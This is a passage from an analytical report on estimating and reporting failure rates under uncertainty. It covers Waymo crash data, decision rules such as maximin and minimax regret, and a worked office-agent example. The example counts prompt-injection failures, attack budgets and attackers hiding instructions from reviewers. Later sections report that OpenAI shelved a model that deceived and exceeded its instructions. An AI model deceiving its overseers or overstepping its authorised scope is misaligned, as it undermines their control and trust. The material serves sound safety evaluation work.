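Waymo has driven enough miles to measure more common outcomes. The table compares its crash counts with the numbers expected if average human drivers had driven the same distance in the same areas. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's counts but not for uncertainty in the human rate.

| Outcome | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
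| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury in an intersection crash between vehicles | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear crash | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

These reductions are large, and chance cannot explain them. The serious-injury count is the least settled. It is three, the same as in Waymo's March 2026 release, which covered 51 million fewer miles, but Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks their severity as unknown until it obtains the reports. If three more crashes were later classified as serious-injury crashes, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%.

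Other comparisons also favour Waymo. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that a peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 85% fewer serious injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving, and TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Based on 64 Waymo crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 60% to 76%.

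The IIHS counted only crashes that the police would normally record. These made up only 22% of the 736 crashes that companies had reported with automation engaged, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Companies must report even minor contact, while human drivers often don't report it, so counting every reported crash would make automated cars look several times worse.

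### Adjusting the human benchmark

Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and weights each small area by its share of Waymo's own miles. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is three per million miles, but a taxi fleet that does three quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a human rate of five.

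Waymo also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from police records. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 696 instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that the true share may differ between cities, but its confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty.

The benchmark does not adjust for when the cars drive, because the traffic estimates are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the benchmark is too low if Waymo does more of its driving at night than human drivers do, and too high if it does less.

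Empty cars may also be a problem, because they have fewer people in them to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California. Waymo replies that airbags deploy even in empty cars, and that airbag crashes have fallen as much as serious injuries. This is a good reply, but it does not show how much empty cars contribute to the fall in serious injuries.

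The average human driver may also seem too easy a comparison, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. In a study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, Waymo's vehicles had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims over 25 million miles than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, which suggests that the age of the cars explains little of the difference. Waymo cannot make the same comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

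### A new city, season or software version

The benchmark compares Waymo with human drivers on the roads Waymo used. Waymo's performance elsewhere is harder to predict, as the injury-crash rates for its five areas show.

| Area | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
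| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Applying Phoenix's 71% reduction to San Francisco's human crash rate would predict 1.94 crashes per million miles, nearly three times the actual figure. Applying San Francisco's 90% reduction to Los Angeles would predict 0.25, less than a third of the actual figure. Waymo's own rates vary much less between cities than the human ones, so using its rate from another city would have worked better. But 271 million miles in five American cities with little snow provide almost no evidence about how the cars would handle snow.

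The overall reduction in injury crashes also depends on the mix of crash types. Waymo's reduction is much larger for intersection crashes than for front-to-rear crashes, in which another driver may run into the back of its car. If half of all human injury crashes in a place were front-to-rear, the same reductions for each type would give an overall reduction of about 69%.

The mix can also change within one city. Between the March and June releases, San Francisco's human benchmark fell from 7.25 to 6.71. If Waymo did not change its method, the newest 15 million miles were driven in areas where the human rate averages about 4.3.

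Software updates change how the cars drive. In an example on Waymo's site, its cars had 34 airbag crashes over 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million miles. The later 200 million miles added 46, or 0.23 per million. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop this large, but better software or easier roads could. The overall rate of 0.29 is therefore a poor estimate for the current cars. Waymo pools results across software versions because results for each version would be less precise, and it uses a separate safety assessment to approve each release.

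Zhao and colleagues warn against extrapolating such a trend, because any update can make a car worse. At Waymo's recent mileage, an update that doubled the rate of injury crashes would add two or three a week, and the company would probably notice within a month or two. If Waymo's fatality rate matched the human average, an update that doubled it would add only about two deaths a year, and the company could need years to distinguish that increase from chance.

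Past miles can still count as evidence if there is reason to believe that the change did not make the car less safe. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million clean miles in one city. That is enough for 95% confidence there because the assessor started out 90% sure that the car was 100 times safer than human drivers. If the assessor is certain that a second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, the car needs 19 million clean miles in the second city, and if the assessor is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. The same calculation applies to a new software version.

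Beyond a certain point, more failure-free miles in the first city increase the number needed in the second. The extra miles make it likely that the car is extraordinarily safe in the first city, so it is harder to believe that the car is at least as safe in the second.

### Restricting where the cars may drive

A developer who does not know how a car will perform in snow can bar it from driving in snow. The share of snowy miles is then zero, so nobody has to estimate that share or the crash rate in snow. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. They can define it by area, road type, speed, weather and time of day, and extend it when tests support doing so.

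Such a limit narrows the ambiguity set only if the car stays within that limit. A boundary on a map is easy to enforce, but snow can begin during a journey, and the car must then detect it and stop somewhere safe. The developer also can't control what other road users do within the permitted area.

The human benchmark must cover the same driving conditions as the automated vehicles. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles applies to cars that can drive wherever people can, and they note that more limited automation needs a different comparison. If the human fatality rate in the permitted conditions is half the national average, a fleet must drive 550 million miles without a fatality to show that its rate is no higher. Restricting the conditions makes past miles a better guide to future ones, but it can make it harder to prove that the car is safer than a person.

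The office agent's developer could restrict use in the same way. Allowing only tested tools would reduce the share of tasks with unfamiliar tools to zero and lower the upper failure rate from 29 to 25 per 100,000. If the developer also limited the agent to reading files from the customer's own staff, and this kept hostile content below 0.5% of tasks, the upper rate would fall to 2.5. The developer can enforce a list of tools in software, but the 0.5% would still be an estimate, because staff paste in text from outside and attackers can take over their accounts.

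## Choosing an action when the failure rate is a range

The developer of the office agent now has several figures for its failure rate and must decide whether to release it. To compare them, suppose a completed task is worth 1 and an irreversible loss is worth −10,000. Releasing the agent is then worth 1 minus 10,000 times the failure rate per task.

| Formulation | What the evaluator supplied | Failures per 100,000 tasks | Value of release per task |
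| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal mix | Past traffic | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| Lower and upper rates | A floor and a ceiling for each class | 0.25 to 29 | 0.98 to −1.9 |
| Robust bound on class shares | Odds of hostile content up to 10 times higher | 5.5 | 0.45 |
| Robust bound, likelihood ratio | No input more than 10 times as common | 10.8 | −0.08 |
| Robust bound, total variation | A radius of 0.01 | 1,001 | −99 |
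| Weighted scenarios | Three scenarios and their weights | 4.2 | 0.58 |

The interval requires the least knowledge. The evaluator has to say that more than 5% hostile content is not credible, but doesn't have to say how likely 4% is. Scenario weights require the most, because someone has to put a probability on an attack campaign, but they give a single number that can be used directly in a cost calculation. A robust bound requires only a radius, but few people can judge a radius unless it limits something they can name, such as the odds of hostile content.

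None of the three approaches deals fully with attackers. The interval allows for attackers who send a larger volume of hostile content, but it holds the failure rate within each class fixed, so it doesn't allow for attackers who write more effective content. A robust bound covers the worst distribution within the radius, but real attackers have no reason to stay within it. With scenarios, the probability of the campaign may depend on the decision. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, assumes that the state of the world does not depend on the decision. That is reasonable for a coin toss, but a widely released agent is a more attractive target than a restricted one, so experts should estimate the probability of a campaign separately for each option.

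Untested inputs are a problem for all three. A new kind of task that always caused a failure would cancel the value of release at the nominal mix if it made up one task in 11,000. The interval and the scenarios omit such tasks unless the evaluator adds a class or a scenario for them. The likelihood-ratio bound excludes them, and the total variation bound assumes that they all fail.

Readers could also mistake the upper end of an interval for a forecast, a robust bound for an unconditional guarantee, or the weighted average for a measurement. More than half of the weighted average comes from the judgement that a campaign has a 10% chance of happening.

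### Three options

The developer can release the agent fully, release it with restrictions on what it may read, or withhold it. The restrictions hold hostile content to 0.1% of tasks but reduce the value of a task from 1 to 0.5. Withholding the agent has a value of 0.

| Value per task | Full release | Restricted release | Withholding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal mix | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Best mix in the set | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0 |
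| Worst mix in the set | −1.9 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Weighted scenarios | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 1.95 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The interval comes from a set of deployment mixes with 1% to 20% unfamiliar tools and 0.01% to 5% hostile content. At the observed failure rates, restricted release has a higher expected value than withholding under every mix in the set. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare three rules for choosing with a set of distributions, and all three reject an option if another has a higher expected value under every distribution. All three rules therefore reject withholding, which leaves a choice between full and restricted release.

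### What the decision rules recommend

Someone who accepts the scenario weights can maximise expected value, which favours full release by 0.58 to 0.32. This rule gives the same answer whether the 10% weight on a campaign comes from decades of records or from a guess.

Maximin expected utility instead ranks each option by its lowest expected value over the set, so it favours restricted release, by 0.05 to −1.9. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms must choose as if they followed this rule for some set of distributions. Most of the axioms are standard, such as the requirement that preferences be transitive. Two are distinctive:

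- *Uncertainty aversion.* If you are indifferent between two options, you like a random mixture of them at least as much as either one. In the earlier urn, where 60 of the 90 marbles are blue or yellow, a bet on either colour might have no chance of winning. But if you toss a fair coin to decide which of the two to bet on, you have a 1/3 chance whatever the urn contains.
- *Certainty-independence.* Mixing two options with the same sure outcome never changes which of them you prefer. Ordinary expected utility theory requires this for mixtures with any third option, which would rule out a preference for the coin toss.

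The theorem supports maximin as a consistent way to choose, but it does not determine how large the set should be. Two people who both satisfy the axioms can have very different sets.

The Hurwicz rule scores each action by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. Full release ranks first only if the best case gets more than about 80% of the weight. That weight reflects the decision-maker's optimism, and no test of the agent can determine it.

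Under minimax regret, a developer compares each option with the one that would have been best for the mix that actually occurs, so a missed benefit counts as a loss, unlike under maximin. If hostile content reaches 5%, full release loses 1.95 per task compared with restriction. Restriction loses at most 0.5, when there is little hostile content and full release would have been safe. The developer chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is again restriction.

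The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule called E-admissibility. It accepts an option only if that option has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set (Levi 1999, *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*). Both kinds of release meet this condition, so the developer needs another criterion to choose between them. Levi allows maximin for this purpose and says it is then "not a counsel of pessimism", because the decision-maker has already used everything they believe about the probabilities.

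E-admissibility can exclude the option that maximin selects. In an example from Troffaes, a coin lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%. Consider three of the bets on offer:

- one pays 2.35 whatever happens;
- one pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails;
- one pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads.

Maximin selects the sure payment of 2.35, since the expected value of the second bet could be as low as 2.28. But the sure payment is never the best choice, because the second bet is worth more if the chance of heads is above 35% and the third is worth more if it is below 41%. Levi would therefore reject the sure payment. Walley's rule, maximality, permits it because no single alternative is better under every probability.

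The office agent's developer would face the same disagreement over releasing the agent without restrictions to only 60% of customers. Full release is better than this if its value is positive, and restricted release is better if the value of full release is negative. The partial release is therefore never the best option, although neither full nor restricted release beats it under every mix. A developer might still want it as a pilot for what they could learn, which these values leave out.

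### Weighting the bad scenarios more heavily

Expected value treats ambiguity as ordinary chance, while maximin ignores how likely the worst distribution is. *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) proposes an intermediate rule. The decision-maker calculates an option's expected utility under each distribution, applies an increasing function φ to each result, and averages the transformed values using the distributions' weights. The rule ranks options as expected value does if φ is linear, but gives more influence to distributions with low expected utility if φ is concave.

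One choice is φ(v) = −exp(−k·v), where a larger k means more aversion to ambiguity. At k = 1, a small loss in one scenario counts about 2.7 times as much as the same loss in an equally likely scenario whose value is higher by 1. The table applies this function to the three scenarios and converts the results back to equivalent guaranteed values per task.

| Aversion to ambiguity | Full release | Restricted release |
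| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| k = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| k = 1 | 0.13 | 0.31 |

The preference changes at a k of about 0.67. As k grows without limit, the rule approaches maximin over the three scenarios.

This model's main advantage is that it separates beliefs from attitudes. Two managers can agree that a campaign has a 10% chance and still choose differently because one dislikes ambiguity more. Denti and Pomatto (2022) show that beliefs and attitudes can both be recovered from a person's choices when that person believes data could eventually reveal the true distribution. This condition fits the task mix well, since the developer will know most of it after a year of use. But the model still needs scenario weights, and it adds a curve that most managers would find even harder to specify.

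### The break-even share

The developer can avoid choosing a rule by asking how much hostile content it would take to change the decision. Let u and h be the percentages of tasks with unfamiliar tools and hostile content. When h is at least 0.1, the values per task are

full release: 1 − 0.02·u − 0.5·h

restricted release: 0.5 − 0.02·u − 0.05

The difference is 0.55 − 0.5·h, so full release is better as long as hostile content stays below the break-even share of 1.1% of tasks. The share of unfamiliar tools cancels out because it affects both options equally.

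Regulators use the same approach. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, describes an American rule requiring rear-view cameras in new vehicles. The government expected costs of $546 million to $620 million and could put a value on only $265 million to $396 million of benefits. It could not value others, such as sparing parents the anguish of killing their own child while reversing. On most reasonable assumptions the gap was at least $200 million, so the question became whether the unvalued benefits were worth that much. When an agency can't answer such a question, Sunstein wants it to state the conditions under which the rule would be justified.

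The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) describes a similar calculation for a 2015 food-safety rule. Outbreaks and deliberate contamination are too sporadic to forecast, but the Food and Drug Administration could work out how much illness the rule would have to prevent for its benefits to cover its costs.

People who disagree about probabilities can often agree on a decision once they know the break-even point. In the three-scenario model, full release has the higher expected value if the chance of a campaign is below about 20%. Experts who estimate 5% and 15% would both release the agent, so they don't need to agree on a number. If a third expert estimates 30%, the group only needs to resolve whether the chance is above or below about 20%.

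As the 20% figure also shows, the developer should compare the 1.1% break-even share with the average hostile share across scenarios, not the most likely share. Suppose the hostile share has a 90% chance of staying at 0.1% and a 10% chance of rising to 15%. It will probably be far below break-even, but its average is about 1.6%, so restriction is better by about 0.25 per task. Farber (2014) warns regulators against this mistake in *Breaking Bad*. Agencies that ask only whether a harm will probably exceed the break-even point can miss a small chance that it exceeds that point by a large margin.

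Farber also doubts that officials who can't estimate a risk can reliably say how large it might be. His examples of dangers that agencies failed to anticipate include large blowouts at deep-water oil rigs and a tsunami that leads to reactor meltdowns. His doubt is a serious objection to the claim that hostile content could never reach 1.1%. It is a weaker objection to the break-even calculation, which doesn't depend on an estimate of the future share of hostile content.

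The break-even share depends on the cost of a failure and on how often hostile content succeeds. If a failure costs 20,000 instead of 10,000, the break-even share falls to 0.6%. If attackers find a method that works 5% of the time instead of 0.5%, it falls to 0.2%. More generally, full release is better as long as the hostile content that the restrictions would keep out causes fewer than 5 failures per 100,000 tasks. This threshold still depends on the cost of a failure, but it allows for the share and the success rate to rise together, as they probably would in a real campaign.

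### Robust decision making

When many quantities are uncertain, analysts need a computer to find the break-even points. In robust decision making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, they start with a proposed plan and model it under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They then look for the few conditions that best separate the cases where the plan succeeds from those where it fails. The decision-makers judge how plausible those conditions are, modify the plan and repeat the process.

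*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes an analysis of American federal terrorism insurance, which Congress was considering whether to renew in 2007. Of 17 uncertain quantities, the two that mattered most were the chance of an attack with losses above $40 billion and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay. Two government bodies had assumed that Congress would pay none of these losses and concluded that the programme would cost taxpayers money. At almost any other level of compensation, the programme would save taxpayers money. Nobody could predict what a future Congress would do, but many people thought it unrealistic to assume that it would pay nothing, and Congress renewed the programme.

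The Port of Los Angeles used the method to decide whether to protect a container terminal against extreme sea-level rise during its next upgrade. Lempert (2014) reports in *Embedding (some) benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty* that protection would save money in about a third of 500 simulated futures. Most of these futures combined rapid sea-level rise, a terminal lifetime of at least 50 years and stormier seas. The analysts calculated that protection was worthwhile if this combination was more than 7% likely.

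They put the chance of the sea-level condition at 14% to 16%, so the other two conditions together needed a probability of roughly 47% to reach 7%. (Lempert gives 67%, which is about what each would need separately.) The evidence on storms and terminal lifetimes did not support a figure that high, so the port could reasonably decline the protection even though it cost only 1% as much as the upgrade. The 7% also depended on the analysts' assumption that all the simulated futures within each group were equally likely.

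The method also encourages plans that change as information arrives. In another case from Lempert and colleagues, a Californian water agency's plan ran well over its expected cost in about 120 of 200 simulated futures. When the agency added a review every five years, with corrective action if a shortage was developing, the number fell to about 30. (These counts are not probabilities, since the analysts chose the futures to cover a wide range.)

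The office agent's developer could likewise begin with full release and switch to restricted release if hostile content passes 1.1%. If the switch takes a month and a campaign lasts all year, this flexible plan raises the value in the campaign scenario from −1.56 to 0.23 and the weighted average from 0.58 to 0.76. Its largest regret is 0.16, much lower than for either fixed option. Only maximin still favours restriction from the start, because the flexible plan's worst case is −0.11.

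This seems the best plan considered here, but it relies on the developer noticing the campaign and on the damage being spread over the year. If ten million tasks are spread evenly over the year, the agent would cause about 210 irreversible losses in the month before the switch. A campaign that did all its harm in the first week would end before the restrictions took effect.

### Which measurement to buy

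A test is worth running only if some result would change the decision. Learning in advance whether a campaign will happen would let the developer restrict the agent only when necessary. In the three-scenario model, that knowledge is worth up to 0.195 per task, or nearly two million over ten million tasks. Learning whether new tools will launch is worth nothing for this decision, because full release beats restriction by 0.5 either way.

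The flexible plan provides most of the benefit of a perfect forecast because it responds to a campaign within a month. Monitoring is therefore worthwhile. If the developer checks 1,000 randomly chosen tasks, about one will contain hostile content under the nominal mix and about 50 will during a campaign. However, the count will be too low if the attackers hide their instructions so well that reviewers miss them.

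More trials with the existing hostile documents would add little. Using the 95% upper limit for the failure rate on these documents (0.63%) instead of the observed 0.5% lowers the break-even share only from 1.1% to 0.9%. A test with stronger attackers is more likely to change the decision. In Gray Swan's tests of Anthropic's Opus 5, a better-trained attacker raised the attack success rate 34-fold. Even a tenfold increase would lower the office agent's break-even share to 0.2%.

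The most useful test depends partly on the decision rule. Another million routine trials could hardly affect the choice between the two kinds of release, because both involve mostly routine tasks. Trials with unfamiliar tools don't affect that choice either, but they matter to a developer who uses maximin and is considering withholding the agent. The worst-case value of restricted release is barely above zero, at 0.05. It would fall to zero if the failure rate with unfamiliar tools were 0.0225% instead of the observed 0.02%, which is based on just two failures.

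### Whether worst-case rules block everything useful

Critics of worst-case rules object that some distribution always makes a new product look terrible, so a cautious developer would never release anything. The office agent example partly supports this objection. If any single input can become ten times as common, the worst case is −0.08 for full release and −0.58 for restricted release, because the restrictions don't prevent the remaining failing inputs from becoming more common. Maximin then favours withholding the agent. With the total variation bound, maximin would favour withholding it even if it were ten times safer.

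This objection applies mainly to carelessly chosen sets. With the class-based set, maximin permits restricted release, and it would permit full release if the developer had good evidence that hostile content could not exceed 1.1%. Minimax regret is less strict and would permit full release with a ceiling of up to 2.1%. The developer could aim for either limit, for example by building a filter that reliably keeps hostile content below it.

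Withholding needs a worst-case value too, because a value of 0 assumes that nothing goes wrong without the agent. If office workers doing the same tasks by hand lost irreplaceable files 10 times in 100,000 tasks, withholding would be worth −1, and even full release, at −0.08, would be better.

The objection still has some force when nobody can justify a ceiling. A set of distributions that reflects the real uncertainty may then be so wide that maximin forbids every release, even though most people would consider the worst distributions absurd. Lempert suggests a compromise, giving up some expected value for results that are less sensitive to wrong assumptions, so that decision-makers can choose how much precaution they want. They then have to defend that choice, but it is at least a question about values that managers and regulators can debate.

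### Sure loss

Another objection is that people with imprecise probabilities can accept a series of decisions that leaves them worse off whatever happens. The simplest version of this objection is false. If you accept only bets with a positive expected value under every distribution in your set, the bets together also have a positive expected value under each distribution, so they can't lose in every outcome. Troffaes notes that someone's stated buying prices expose them to a sure loss exactly when no distribution is consistent with those prices.

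Someone who applies maximin to each choice separately can miss a sure gain. Levi discusses two bets on an event of completely unknown probability. One pays $55 if the event happens and loses $45 if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. Someone who uses maximin declines each bet when offered it separately, although the two together pay $10 for certain. A developer with two agents could miss a sure gain in the same way if attackers will concentrate on one of them. Suppose each agent is worth 0.9 per task when left alone and −0.6 under attack, and they handle equal numbers of tasks. A developer who applied maximin to each agent separately would release neither, but releasing both yields an average of 0.15 per task whichever one the attackers choose.

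Levi replies that someone who expects both offers should consider them together and accept both. Someone who doesn't expect the second offer has made no mistake by declining the first. This argument is convincing for a single developer with a list of products. It is harder to apply when separate teams make the decisions or a regulator reviews one product at a time.

New information can make the choice harder by widening the range of failure rates. Suppose hostile content will make up 1% of the office agent's tasks, and attackers will use either only emails or only web pages, with equal probability. Full release is worth 0.44 and restricted release 0.39, so the developer spends money preparing a full release. The developer then learns that attackers will use emails. Because nobody recorded whether emails or web pages caused the failures in the trials, the worst case for full release falls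 to −0.06, and a developer using maximin switches to restricted release. Learning that attackers will use web pages would have had the same effect, so the preparation was certain to be wasted.

A developer who foresees this can choose a plan for the whole sequence and stick to it. Before the news arrives, a plan of full release regardless of the news is worth more than a plan of restricted release regardless of the news. But once the news arrives, breaking the plan will rank higher under maximin, so the developer needs a way to bind itself to the plan. E-admissibility causes less trouble here, because full and restricted release are both still acceptable after the news and the developer can keep to the plan.

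## What an evaluator's report should state

The office agent's developer could compare full and restricted release because it had the failure counts for each class of task, the traffic mix and the cost of a failure. People outside the company can repeat or dispute that calculation only if the evaluator publishes these figures. The safety documents AI companies released in autumn 2026 contain some of these figures, but mostly compare models on difficult tests instead of estimating how often a model will fail in use.

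### Current reports

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), which recommends how to design, run and report them, defines a safety evaluation as a test of whether the model did the right thing on a specific input. This concerns q(x), the chance of failure on one input, and not how common the input is. Anthropic writes that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", and when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built.

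OpenAI built the main safety benchmarks in its GPT-6 Astra system card around difficult real conversations that earlier models had not handled well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. To estimate the overall failure rate from them, a reader needs to know what share of traffic is this difficult. If a model fails on 5% of the difficult conversations and never on the others, it fails in 5 of every 100,000 conversations when one in 1,000 is difficult, but in only 0.05 of every 100,000 when one in 100,000 is difficult.

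Statistical uncertainty is easier to report. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for its tests on a fixed set of jailbreaks. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. These intervals do not account for changes in the mix of questions.

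A report that gives a ratio of failure rates should also give the counts behind it. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If two models were equally prone to misbehave and received 30 flags between them, a given model would receive 10 or fewer about 5% of the time. With 1,500 flags, the same ratio, a split of 500 to 1,000, would practically never happen by chance.

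Like Anthropic, OpenAI reports attack results both as an average and by the number of attempts allowed. Averaged over single queries, resistance to hostile instructions planted in content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. In a separate test, attackers adapt over several turns, and the model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If all targets were equally vulnerable, an attacker facing a failure rate of 0.21% per query would still succeed against 34% of them within 200 attempts.

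Results can go out of date within days. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a version without OpenAI's separate biological classifiers rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. A refusal rate for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore means little unless the evaluator also names the safeguards in place.

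OpenAI keeps change logs for its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and its GPT-6 Astra card. In September it corrected some of Astra's health results after finding a misconfigured test, and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. These logs are useful, but they record changes only after they are made. Readers also need to know in advance which changes would invalidate a result.

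### Risk estimates in words

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states its main claims in words rather than numbers. Anthropic considers unknown severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose one reader takes these phrases to mean 1% and 80%, and another takes them to mean 10% and 50%. The first reader would then put the chance of misalignment that the safeguards would not contain at 0.2%, and the second would put it at 5%, which is 25 times higher.

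Anthropic gives four arguments for "very unlikely", each of which alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify the stronger conclusion if they are at least partly independent. To give a numerical estimate, the company would have to decide how independent they are.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits developers of the most powerful models to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, but the estimate can be a verbal rating such as "moderate". Developers must describe the model's current and expected use, but not the share of each kind of use, and they can choose their own sample sizes. The Code does require a safety margin for uncertainty and testers who match the realistic abilities of people who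 might misuse the model, which is a form of attack budget.

The Code requires developers to update their report to regulators when something materially undermines its conclusions, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

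If the campaign against the office agent began just after an update, and the agent handled ten million tasks a year, the agent would cause about 1,280 irreversible losses in the six months before the next scheduled update, compared with 54 at the nominal rate. The duty to update after a material change therefore matters more than the schedule, but it works only if the developer monitors the mix of tasks.

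### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to exceed its instructions without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which covered staying within its authorised scope and reporting its own actions.

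The decision is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release. But OpenAI published only a comparison and its conclusion. Without the failure rates, the numbers of trials and the acceptable limit, outsiders can't tell whether the model narrowly missed a fixed standard or only had to be no worse than its predecessor.

These standards can lead to different decisions. Suppose a new version of the office agent fails in 80 of 10,000 hostile trials instead of 50. A developer that forbids any increase in failures would keep the old version. A developer that weighs harms against benefits would calculate that the extra failures do about 0.18 of harm per task, averaged over the three scenarios, and would release the new version if its work was worth at least 18% more. Both policies are defensible, but a reader needs to know which one the developer follows.

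### What different readers need

Customers who want the failure rate for their own mix of tasks can calculate it from the agent's failure rate for each class of task. For example, a law firm that expects unfamiliar tools in 1% of its tasks and hostile content in 2% would calculate 10.2 failures per 100,000 tasks for the office agent, over nine times the nominal rate.

The report should state the number of failures and the number of trials, because another evaluator needs both to calculate the uncertainty in the failure rate. Two failures in 10,000 trials and 200 in a million give the same observed rate, but the 95% upper limits are about 63 and 22 per 100,000. The evaluator can also combine these counts with the results of further trials.

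Whoever decides on a release needs the break-even share, and a regulator who reviews the product later needs to know what would invalidate the claim. Both need to know what the evaluator counted. Zhao distinguishes a failure from the procedure for judging whether one occurred, which can miss failures or flag acceptable results. Zhao also wants assessors to define where a task ends and state how they count tasks that the user abandons.

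*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) warns against treating a test as direct evidence about a different task. For example, a model that can spot errors added to published laboratory protocols may not be able to help someone whose own experiment has failed. Similarly, the office agent's trials measured destructive actions, so they provide no evidence about whether it leaks files.

The evaluator should also report the system's refusal rate, because an office agent that refused every task would never delete anything but would be useless. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* recommends counting needless refusals as failures alongside harmful responses. It is better to report the refusal rate separately from the rate of harmful failures, because a single total would treat a refused request and a destroyed archive as equally bad.

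Attack success also needs its own entry, for companies that expect a determined attacker.

### The office agent's report

| Item | Statement |
| --- | --- |
| Failure | An irreversible destructive action, such as deleting the only copy of a folder |
| Unit of exposure | One complete task, begun from a fresh state |
| Routine tasks | 0 failures in 1,000,000 trials; 95% upper limit 0.3 per 100,000 |
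| Unfamiliar tools | 2 failures in 10,000 trials, or 20 per 100,000; upper limit 63 |
| Hostile content | 50 failures in 10,000 trials, or 500 per 100,000; upper limit 630 |
| Nominal mix | 97% routine, 2.9% unfamiliar tools and 0.1% hostile content, from past traffic; 1.08 failures per 100,000 tasks |
| Range | 0.25 to 29 per 100,000, if unfamiliar tools make up 1% to 20% of tasks, hostile content makes up 0.01% to 5%, and the observed class rates hold |
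| Formula for other mixes | 0.2·u + 5·h per 100,000, where u and h are the percentages of tasks with unfamiliar tools and hostile content |
| Attack success | 0.5% per attempt, using documents the evaluator assembled; between 0.5% and 63% of targets after 200 attempts each, depending on how much targets differ |
| Break-even share | Full release is better than restricted release while hostile content stays below 1.1% of tasks, if one loss cancels the value of 10,000 tasks and the restrictions halve a task's value |
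| Not tested | Attackers who adapt; new kinds of document; hostile content that arrives through unfamiliar tools; emails and web pages separately; tasks that share memory |
| Changes that void the claim | A new model version; new tools or safeguards; hostile content above 1.1% of tasks; a more successful attack method; evidence that the grader missed failures |

The developer can monitor the 1.1% limit with a small monthly sample. Suppose staff check 1,000 random tasks a month and raise an alarm if at least five contain hostile content. They would raise a false alarm in about 0.4% of months if the share is at its nominal 0.1%, and would raise the alarm in about 98% of months if the share is 1.1%, provided they recognise hostile content.

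### What to withhold

Detailed reports can expose business secrets or help attackers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both as reasons the company does not publish all of its safety information. The company instead wants outside evaluators to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

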